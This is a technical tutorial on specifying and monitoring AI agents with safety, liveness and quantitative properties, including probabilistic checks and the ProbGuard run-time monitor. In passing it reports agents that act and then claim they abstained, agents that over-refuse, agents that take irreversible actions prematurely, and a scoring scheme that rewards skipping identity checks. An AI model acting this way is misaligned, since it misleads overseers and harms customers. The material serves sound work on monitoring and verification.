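For the refund agent, we can write this down with four more events. "Valid" holds at every step where the shop's records support the claim, "failed" means that the customer didn't pass the identity check, "refuse" means that the agent explicitly refuses, and "handover" means that the agent passes the case to a human.

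- Every request gets an outcome: G (req → F (refund ∨ refuse ∨ handover)).
- The agent refuses only with a reason: G (refuse → ¬valid ∨ O failed).
- The agent pays only valid claims: G (refund → valid).
- The agent doesn't refuse after paying: G (refuse → ¬O refund).

The first rule is a recurrence property and excludes the idle agent. The other three are safety properties. The second rule excludes the agent that refuses everything. A log is enough to prove a breach of this rule, because any prefix that ends with the refusal of a valid claim from a customer who hasn't failed the check is a bad prefix. A monitor can therefore detect over-refusal, and an enforcer can block it.

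The fourth rule covers what Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention, in which an agent takes the action and then says that it has abstained. They found this in 115 runs, or 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have abstained. The first rule excludes what happened in another 17.8%, where the agent took no wrong action but didn't say that it was abstaining, so the user couldn't know what was wrong.

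The agent must not control the events that excuse a refusal. If "valid" required a completed identity check, an agent that never asked for identification could refuse every claim and still comply. The shop therefore has to determine validity from the order data and record "failed" only after the agent has requested identification.

The specification can keep refusal harmless for as long as possible by requiring the agent to postpone steps it can't undo. For the flight, the rule is ¬cancel W available, where "available" means that the agent has found a suitable replacement. Seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Under this rule, the original booking would still have been in place at that point.

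An agent that hands every case to a human still satisfies all four refund rules. The shop can list the permitted grounds for a handover, as it did for refusals. A cap on the share of cases handed over would be a hyperproperty, like a limit on the average response time.

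## Safety and liveness for agents that behave randomly

A language model draws its words at random, so the refund agent may follow a rule in one run and break it in the next. Such an agent does not strictly satisfy the property, however rare the breaches are, but we can still ask how likely a run is to comply.

An agent that behaves randomly is usually modeled as a Markov chain, which has a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the run reached it. In a Markov decision process, an agent also chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing the actions, and fixing one turns the decision process into a Markov chain. The probability of a prefix is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these products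 determine the probability of every LTL property.

### How risks and chances add up

If the agent breaks a safety rule with probability 0.1% at each step, whatever has happened before, it gets through n steps without a breach with probability 0.999ⁿ. If each attempt to close a case succeeds with probability 10%, regardless of earlier attempts, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

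| n | No breach in n steps | Success within n attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | almost 100% |

If each step carries a fixed risk of a breach and a fixed chance of finishing, however small, then on an endless run the safety property G ¬bad has probability 0 and the liveness property F done has probability 1. To keep 99% of 1,000-step runs free of breaches, the agent needs a risk of at most about 1 in 100,000 per step. Closing cases early doesn't remove the shop's overall risk, because the risk accumulates across cases. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, 100 cases of ten steps each have the same 37% chance of avoiding a breach as a single 1,000-step run.

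These figures assume that the probability at each step is the same after every history. The limits also hold under the weaker assumption that the risk or the chance never falls below some fixed positive level. If the risk falls quickly, some runs stay clean forever. For example, exactly half of runs stay clean forever when the risks at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

Errors may also have a common cause. Suppose the agent misreads a rule in 1% of runs, breaks it with probability 10% at every step of those runs, and never breaks it in the others. An auditor who counts breaches over all steps still finds a rate of 0.1%, even though 99% of runs never have a breach. However the errors cluster, the probability of at least one breach is at most the sum of the risks of the individual steps. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per step therefore gives at most a 1% chance of a breach in 1,000 steps.

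Liveness can fail when the outcomes of repeated attempts are correlated. If 10% of customers have documents that pass every identity check and the rest have none that do, the first attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and repeating it never helps. Success can also become impossible after a mistake. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 10%, permanently locks the customer's account with probability 5%, and otherwise changes nothing. The agent then eventually succeeds with probability 10/15, or two thirds, even if there is no limit on retries.

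### When a property has probability 1

To prove that the refund workflow closes every case, we had to assume that the payment is weakly fair. If each payment attempt instead succeeds with some fixed positive probability, the workflow eventually closes the case (F done) with probability 1. This holds whether the tool times out 1% of the time or 99%, although the average number of tries rises from about 1 to 100.

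A bottom component is a set of states that can all reach one another and that no transition leaves. With probability 1, a run of any finite chain enters a bottom component and then visits each of its states infinitely often, as *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) recalls. From every state, some path of at most n steps leads to a bottom component, where n is the number of states. The probability of taking such a path has a fixed positive minimum so, as with repeated attempts, the run keeps getting new chances to enter one.

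For an LTL property, we run the chain alongside a deterministic automaton for the property. Almost all runs that enter a given bottom component of the combined chain visit the same states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts either almost all of them or almost none. The probability of the property is therefore the probability of reaching an accepting bottom component. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) uses this fact to estimate such probabilities from samples. The property has probability 1 exactly when every reachable bottom component is accepting, which we can check from the possible transitions without knowing their probabilities.

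However, *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) points out that even a very improbable transition can affect whether a property holds with probability 1. If the agent can lose a case file with probability one in a billion, the lost case is a second bottom component, and F done no longer has probability 1.

The chain must be finite, because in an infinite chain the transition probabilities can affect whether an event has probability 1. Suppose a service desk has one open request and no upper limit on its backlog. At each step, the backlog grows by one with probability 60% or shrinks by one with probability 40%. The probability that it ever reaches zero is two thirds. If we swap the two percentages, that probability becomes 1, although the possible transitions are the same.

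Randomness can replace a fairness assumption because the runs that fairness excludes have probability 0. *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems* (Varacca and Völzer, 2006) shows that an LTL property of a finite-state system has probability 1 exactly when the system satisfies it under some fairness assumption. A particular fairness assumption may be too weak. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) compares probability 1 with the assumption that an action taken infinitely often in some state has each of its possible results infinitely often. The two agree when the goal is to reach a certain state, but not for all LTL goals. For example, a payment tool that strictly alternates between success and timeout meets the fairness assumption but never succeeds twice in a row, while a tool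 that succeeds at random eventually does so with probability 1.

They found that some published planning algorithms confused the two notions. *Temporal Hyperproperties for Population Protocols* (2024) corrects a similar mistake in work on distributed protocols, using a stronger fairness notion that matches satisfaction with probability 1 for every LTL formula.

Random choice could also repair the proof that failed when a language model was free to look up the order forever. If the model moves on with probability at least 1% at every step, endless lookups have probability 0. But a language model's next step depends on the whole log, so after fifty lookups its probability of moving on may be below 1%. The proof also can't assume that a hostile customer acts at random.

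### Safety and liveness with a probability threshold

A shop might require that at least 99% of runs contain no forbidden action. We can't check this requirement on a single run, because we can't tell from one run how probable it was. Katoen, Song and Zhang therefore apply the definitions of safety and liveness to trees in *Probably Safe or Live* (2014). They unfold a Markov chain into an infinite tree whose branches carry probabilities, and treat a property as a set of such trees. A tree cut off at a finite depth replaces the finite prefix of a run.

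- A property is a safety property if every tree that violates it has a finite-depth part that no continuation can repair.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite-depth tree has a continuation that satisfies it.

In their notation, [F bad]≤0.01 means that a forbidden action ever happens with probability at most 1%.

| Requirement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [F bad]≤0.01 | Safety | A probability above 1% already exceeds 1% at some finite depth |
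| [F bad]<0.01 | Neither | The total may be exactly 1% but lower at every finite depth |
| [F done]≥0.99 | Liveness | Every open case can still close |
| [¬refund U auth]≥0.99 | Neither | Early refunds can make 99% unreachable, but a missing check may still come |

The first two rows differ only in whether exactly 1% is allowed. If the risk is 0.5% at the first step, 0.25% at the second, and so on, the total is 1%. This violates the strict version, but no finite part of the tree shows it.

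The decomposition theorem also holds for trees, by the same proof as for runs. For [¬refund U auth]≥0.99, the safety part is [¬refund W auth]≥0.99, which is the identity rule with a 99% threshold. Katoen and colleagues give an algorithm that splits formulas this way if they have no strict bounds and no nested probability operators.

One of their lemmas incorrectly states that the intersection of two liveness properties is a liveness property unless it is empty. Any safety property is still the intersection of two liveness properties here. To get the first, we add to the safety property all trees in which, with probability 1, the case eventually closes for good. To get the second, we instead add all trees in which, with probability 1, the case eventually stays open for good. Both enlarged properties are live, and their intersection is the original safety property, which need not be empty.

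Katoen and colleagues also show that safety properties have only finite counterexamples and liveness properties have no finite ones. But these counterexamples include the probabilities, which an auditor can only estimate from a sample of logs. If the true breach rate is 1% and runs are independent, the probability of five or more breaches in 100 logs is about 0.3%. Such logs are strong evidence against the requirement but don't prove a violation. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, the auditor needs 299 logs without a breach.

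Sampling can help with liveness too, if the auditor knows something about the chain. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) describes a monitor that works on an unknown finite chain and needs only a lower bound on the probability of each possible transition. After each step, the monitor builds a chain from the states and transitions seen so far and gives the verdict for the component the run is currently in. It also reports a confidence level, which compares how well this chain and the best-fitting chain with the opposite verdict explain the log.

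Suppose every transition has probability at least 1%, and the agent has passed through the same waiting state 1,000 times without replying. If that state had a transition to a reply, the probability that the agent would have missed it every time is at most about 0.004%. The monitor can therefore report a breach of the reply rule with high confidence, but never certainty. Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the verdict is eventually correct and the confidence then grows without limit. The method needs states that recur, so it is hard to apply to a language model whose next step depends on a log that keeps growing.

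### Learning a policy from samples

In reinforcement learning, the agent must find a good policy by trial and error, without knowing the transition probabilities. Its designer may want a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that after a certain number of samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent has a policy that satisfies the requirement with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

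Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL requirement allows such a guarantee in every environment exactly when it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether it holds. F≤k done is finitary, but F done and G ¬bad are not, so neither allows the guarantee in every environment.

To see why, suppose the agent can pay through provider A or provider B, and the goal is F done. In one world, a payment through A closes the case with probability p, and a payment through B freezes the case forever with probability p. Otherwise, nothing happens. In the other world, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that always uses the right provider closes the case with probability 1, and one that always uses the wrong provider never closes it.

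Until the learner sees a case close or freeze, it can't tell the two worlds apart and has to guess. After N samples, it has seen one of these events with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a failure probability of at most δ, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 5%, this is 22 samples if p is 10%, about 2,300 if p is 0.1%, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million, so no number chosen in advance is enough for every p.

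A deadline limits how much a wrong guess can reduce the chance of success. If p is one in a million and the case must close within 100 steps, even the right provider succeeds only 0.01% of the time, so the wrong one is nearly as good.

The proof works for every requirement that isn't finitary. Each has a run that ends in a repeating loop and either satisfies or violates the requirement, but a different ending after any number of repetitions could reverse that result. For G ¬bad, one such run is an endless series of harmless steps, which satisfies the requirement even though a forbidden action could have followed at any point. The rare transition in the two worlds determines whether the agent leaves the loop. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

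The theorem rules out a guarantee for all environments, so one remedy is to assume more about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume that the recurrence time is known. This is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state of some bottom component twice. Under this assumption, their algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all LTL requirements. A known minimum transition probability gives only a very loose upper limit on the recurrence time. For 8 states, a minimum transition probability of 10% and ε = 0.05, their formula gives about 6 billion steps.

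In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) don't assume that the learner knows this minimum. Their algorithm guesses it, and at every stage halves the guess, the permitted error and the failure probability. At some stage the guess is low enough for a PAC guarantee to hold. Later, the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within that error of optimal must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

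They prove this for goals of reaching a state, and the bottom-component argument extends it to all LTL requirements. But "from some stage on, the policy is optimal" is a persistence property, so the designer can never tell from the training log that this stage has been reached.

Another remedy is to change the requirement. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) scores each run between 0 and 1, using a discount factor λ below 1. A run scores λⁿ on F done if the case closes at step n, and 1 − λⁿ on G ¬bad if the first forbidden action comes at step n. Distant events hardly affect the score, so a PAC guarantee is possible without knowing anything about the probabilities.

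The discounted requirement, however, means something different. With λ = 0.99, an agent certain to take a forbidden action at step 500 scores 0.993 for G ¬bad, while an agent that closes the case at step 100 scores only 0.37 for F done. Even the contradictory requirement "never pay a refund, and eventually pay one" scores about 0.5 if the agent pays at step 69. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), several other methods also replace the LTL requirement with a substitute that matches it only in a limit that training never reaches.

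### ProbGuard: raising an alarm before the breach

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned chain to predict breaches during a run. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard estimates the probabilities of transitions between states by counting them in recorded runs. During a new run, it computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one and intervenes if this is below a threshold θ. For deadlines, it adds a countdown to the state, like the counter in a deadline monitor.

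The chain needs a safe ending, such as a completed task, because risk accumulates. If the agent could reach an unsafe state from every other state, the probability of staying safe forever would always be 0, and the alarm would never stop. ProbGuard can also avoid this problem by computing the probability of staying safe for a limited number of steps.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They used 30 recorded runs per task to learn each chain. When the alarm went off, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

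| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With the strictest stopping rule, 87% of runs ended safely but without completing the task. The rule lowered the unsafe rate by 38 percentage points and the completion rate by 49, so inactivity accounted for much of its safety. Warnings had a better balance, lowering the unsafe rate by 27 points and the completion rate by 12. The 27-point drop is the 65.37% relative reduction that Dantas and colleagues cite in support of run-time monitoring.

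The second test used Apollo, a driving system that isn't based on a language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios, but the warning time and false-alarm rate depended heavily on the threshold θ. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven came less than a second ahead, and a single check takes about 0.1 seconds. At θ = 0.7 the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run.

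The predicted probabilities are rough estimates. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs for the household chains to get within 10 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. For the driving chains, they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs under a weaker form of the guarantee. They used 30 runs in both tests and didn't claim to have certified the chains.

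More runs wouldn't correct a poor choice of questions. ProbGuard assumes that the future depends only on the current answers, and its guarantees don't cover errors in that assumption. For example, if none of the questions reveals when the agent has misread a rule, which happens in 1% of runs, all runs without a breach share one state. A chain that gives this state the average risk of 0.1% per step predicts that 37% of 1,000-step runs will avoid a breach, but 99% actually do. The chain also assigns this 0.1% risk to the next step of an agent that has misread the rule, although the real risk is a hundred times higher.

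## Measuring how far a requirement is met

The discounted scores from reinforcement learning give each run a number instead of a yes or no. A shop may want numbers for other requirements too. An agent that always replies after one step and an agent that always takes ten both meet the requirement "reply within 10 steps", but their longest or average response times would distinguish them. Total cost would do the same for agents under a spending limit.

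A quantitative property is a function Φ that gives each run a value. Thomas Henzinger, Nicolas Mazzocchi and Ege Saraç extended safety and liveness to such functions in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues developed the theory further in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023).

### Claims that a log can refute

For every number v, an auditor can ask whether a run's value is at least v. Let the ceiling after a prefix α be sup_β Φ(αβ), the least upper bound on the values of all continuations. A log refutes the claim "the value is at least v" once the ceiling is below v. With ⊤ for the top value, the definitions are:

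- Safety: ∀σ ∈ Run ∀v: if Φ(σ) < v, then ∃i ≥ 0: sup_β Φ(σᵢβ) < v.
- Liveness: ∀σ ∈ Run: if Φ(σ) < ⊤, then ∃v > Φ(σ) ∀i ≥ 0: sup_β Φ(σᵢβ) ≥ v.

Φ is safe if every false claim of this kind is refuted by some prefix. It is live if every run with a value below the top value ⊤ has at least one false claim that no prefix refutes. Boker and colleagues define ⊤ as the least upper bound of the values that runs get. Otherwise, on a scale with an unreachable maximum, a property could fail the liveness test just because every run falls short of it.

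Ordinary properties are the special case with two values, 1 for satisfied and 0 for violated. The only claim that can be false is then that a violating run has a value of at least 1. A prefix refutes this claim if the ceiling has dropped to 0, and such a prefix is called a bad prefix. Safety therefore means that every violating run has a bad prefix, and liveness means that no violating run has one.

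On a single ordered scale, a score Φ is safe exactly when "the value is at least v" is an ordinary safety property for every threshold v.

Response times show how much depends on the direction of the claim:

- The shortest response time is safe. Once the agent has replied to a request after two steps, nothing can make the shortest time three.
- The longest response time is live, because a longer wait may always come. But a prefix refutes every false claim that it is *at most* v. Boker and colleagues call such a property co-safe, the counterpart of a guarantee property.
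- The long-run average is live, and no prefix refutes a claim in either direction. After any log, the agent could reply at once to every later request, or never reply again.

Reversing the order of values turns a co-safe property into a safe one, so the longest response time is safe if shorter times count as better. Total cost is likewise safe if lower totals count as better and no charge is negative. An idle agent then gets the best possible cost score because it incurs no charges.

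The four operators that build properties from prefixes have counterparts when each prefix has a value. The smallest of these values gives a safe property, and the largest gives a co-safe one. The limit superior (the highest level that the values keep approaching) corresponds to recurrence, and the limit inferior (the lowest such level) to persistence. The long-run average is the limit inferior of the running averages. It can be infinite even if the agent obeys the reply rule, because the waits may grow without bound.

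### The decomposition with values

The safety closure of Φ gives each run the greatest lower bound of its ceilings:

cl(Φ)(σ) = inf_i sup_β Φ(σᵢβ)

This is the smallest safe property that is nowhere below Φ. The decomposition theorem for yes-or-no properties carries over, with the minimum in place of the intersection. For every Φ there is a live property Ψ such that, for every run σ,

Φ(σ) = min(cl(Φ)(σ), Ψ(σ)).

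Let Ψ(σ) be Φ(σ) where the closure cl(Φ)(σ) is higher than Φ(σ), and ⊤ where the two are equal. In both cases, the minimum of cl(Φ)(σ) and Ψ(σ) is Φ(σ). To see that Ψ is live, take a run σ with Ψ(σ) < ⊤. Then Ψ(σ) = Φ(σ) < cl(Φ)(σ). The ceiling of Φ never drops below cl(Φ)(σ) along this run. Since Ψ is at least Φ everywhere, the ceiling of Ψ doesn't either. So the claim that Ψ(σ) is at least cl(Φ)(σ) is false, but no prefix of σ refutes it. With two values, Ψ is the liveness part from the original theorem.

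Boker and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a limit n on the longest response time. The value of a run is its average response time if it keeps to the limit and 0 otherwise. The safety part is n if the run keeps to the limit and 0 otherwise. The liveness part is the average response time if the run keeps to the limit and n otherwise. Here are three runs with n = 10, in which each request arrives after the previous reply.

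| Response times | Longest | Average | Safety part | Liveness part | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 6, repeated forever | 6 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 9, repeated forever | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 1, 12, then 2, 1, 6 repeated forever | 12 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the last run, the ceiling is 10 until the third request has gone ten steps without a reply, then drops to 0 for good. In the other two runs, the ceiling stays at 10 because the agent could still take exactly ten steps for every later reply. The safety part therefore enforces the maximum, and the liveness part tracks the average.

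The value in this example is a delay, so a higher value isn't better. A shop would prefer to score compliant runs by 10 minus the average, which gives the three runs scores of 7, 1 and 0 and leaves the safety part unchanged.

### Bounds that only tighten

A monitor can track both the ceiling and the floor, the greatest lower bound on the values still possible. Extending the log can only rule out continuations, so the ceiling never rises and the floor never falls. When the only values are 0 and 1, the bounds give the usual three verdicts: "undecided" while the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, "satisfied" when both are 1, and "violated" when both are 0.

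This is what the bounds look like after each of the first three replies in the run with response times 2, 1, 6:

| Latest response time | Shortest time | Longest time | Long-run average | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 or more | 0 or more | 2 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 or more | 0 or more | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 6 or more | 0 or more | 3 |

The monitor can never establish anything certain about the long-run average. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes QuAK, a tool whose monitor can report either the two bounds or a running average. The running average describes the log so far and doesn't limit the final value.

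A monitor can stop and report an approximate value once the upper and lower bounds on the score are close enough. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* calls a property α-safe if its closure exceeds it by at most α on every run. Suppose a score with finite values, computed as a limit over prefixes, is α-safe and β-co-safe (the mirror-image condition). For any error δ greater than α + β, only finitely many prefixes leave a gap of δ or more between the bounds. A finite-state monitor can store those prefixes and stop updating its answer once the run has passed them.

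For instance, if the discounted score for G ¬bad has a discount factor of 1/2, seven clean steps guarantee a final score between 0.99 and 1, so a monitor with a tolerance of 0.01 can stop there. The customer may still lose as much money from a forbidden action at step 50 as from an earlier one. If the shop adds a bonus of 0.1 for obeying the reply rule, the score is only 0.1-safe, and the monitor can never tell from a log whether the bonus is due.

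### Why discounting brings a goal closer to safety

A property is discounting if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps after which nothing can change the value by ε or more. Boker and colleagues prove that, on a single scale with a suitable notion of distance, the discounting properties are exactly those that are both safe and co-safe.

F done is a liveness property, but requiring its discounted score to reach a fixed positive threshold sets a deadline, which is both a safety and a guarantee property. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score of at least 0.9 means that the case closes by step 10, and a score of at least 0.5 means that it closes by step 68. Only the requirement that the score be greater than 0 is equivalent to F done, and no log can refute it.

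The discount factor thus sets a deadline for each score level. After 459 steps without closing, the score must be below 0.01, so the agent gains almost nothing by finishing. A designer who considers a late refund nearly as good as a prompt one needs a factor closer to 1, but a monitor then needs a longer log to narrow the bounds.

### Computing with quantitative automata

A quantitative automaton labels each transition with a number called a weight. A value function turns the infinite sequence of weights into one value, such as the smallest weight, the long-run average, or a discounted sum, in which the weight at step i is multiplied by λⁱ. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the value of a run is the least upper bound of the values of the automaton's possible paths.

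Chalupa and colleagues list what a program can decide about such automata. "Polynomial space" means the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the automaton's size.

| Question | Smallest or largest weight, limit inferior or superior | Long-run average | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some run score at least v? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Does every run score at least v? | Polynomial space | Undecidable | Open in January 2025 |
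| Is the property safe? | Polynomial space or easier | Exponential space | Always |
| Is the property live? | Polynomial space | Polynomial space | Polynomial space |

For deterministic automata, all these questions take only polynomial time.

A property is safe if it equals its closure. No program can decide whether two arbitrary long-run-average automata are equivalent, but Boker and colleagues test safety without solving that general problem. *QuAK* (2024) describes how to compute the closure by labeling each transition with the highest value still achievable from the state it leads to. On any path, these labels can fall only finitely often, so they eventually stay constant. Boker and colleagues make the closure deterministic, subtract its weights from those of the original automaton, and test whether the difference averages 0 on every run, which they prove is decidable.

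If a property isn't safe, QuAK can return a run that shows why. In one example from Chalupa and colleagues, an automaton models a device's average power use. If the device receives the command "low" forever, its average is 2, but no finite log is enough to rule out an average of at least 4.

Boker and colleagues left open how to decide whether a nondeterministic automaton belongs to the mirror-image classes, co-safety and co-liveness. *Strategic Dominance* (2024) solves this by computing the lowest value the automaton can take.

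An ordinary quantitative automaton can't express the average response time, because its finitely many weights bound every value it produces, while a wait can be arbitrarily long. *Nested* automata remove this bound. *Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent automaton that starts a child automaton at each request. The child adds 1 per step until the reply and returns the total, and the parent averages the totals. If requests arrive at positions 0 and 3 and a single reply at position 5 answers both, the children return 5 and 2, and the average is 3.5. Boker and colleagues count only requests that arrive when no other is waiting, so their average for the same log would be 5.

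The extended tool can decide whether some run has an average response time of at least v, if "average" means the limit superior of the running averages. This is the useful question for a delay, because a designer wants to rule out slow runs. The tool first checks whether single waits can grow without bound. If they can, the answer is yes. Otherwise, an ordinary automaton is enough. With the limit inferior, the problem was still open in May 2026. Whether *every* run has an average of at least v is undecidable.

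Under this definition, a run counts only if every child finishes, so a run with a request that never gets a reply has no average. A tool could therefore correctly report that no run averages 20 steps or more even though the agent can ignore a customer forever. The designer needs to prove separately that every request gets a reply.

### Replacing a hard rule with a score

A score distinguishes good runs from acceptable ones, and a near miss from a disaster. It also gives a learning agent something to improve after it has met the minimum. How the score combines events determines what the designer loses by using it.

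A long-run average is unaffected by any finite stretch of behaviour. If an agent leaves one customer waiting for 1,000 steps and then always replies after two, its long-run average response time is still two steps. In a sum, good events can offset bad ones. Suppose the refund agent gets one point per closed case and loses five per unchecked refund. If it skips three slow identity checks, it has time to close 120 cases instead of 100, and its score rises from 100 to 105. A larger penalty makes each breach reduce the score more, but enough extra cases can still offset it.

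Taking a minimum prevents this exchange. In the response-time example, a run that breaks the limit scores 0 however fast its other replies are. The shop can also prevent the exchange for the identity rule by keeping the rule as the safety part and scoring only the runs that obey it. An enforcer can then still block an unchecked refund without comparing it with anything else. If the shop doesn't want to trade speed against cost either, it can give each run a pair of values, one for each. The definitions and the decomposition also cover values like these, which can't all be ranked against one another.

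The minimum has a drawback on long runs. After a single breach the score stays at 0, so it no longer distinguishes an agent that serves every later customer well from one that gives up. A shop can reduce this problem by scoring each case separately.
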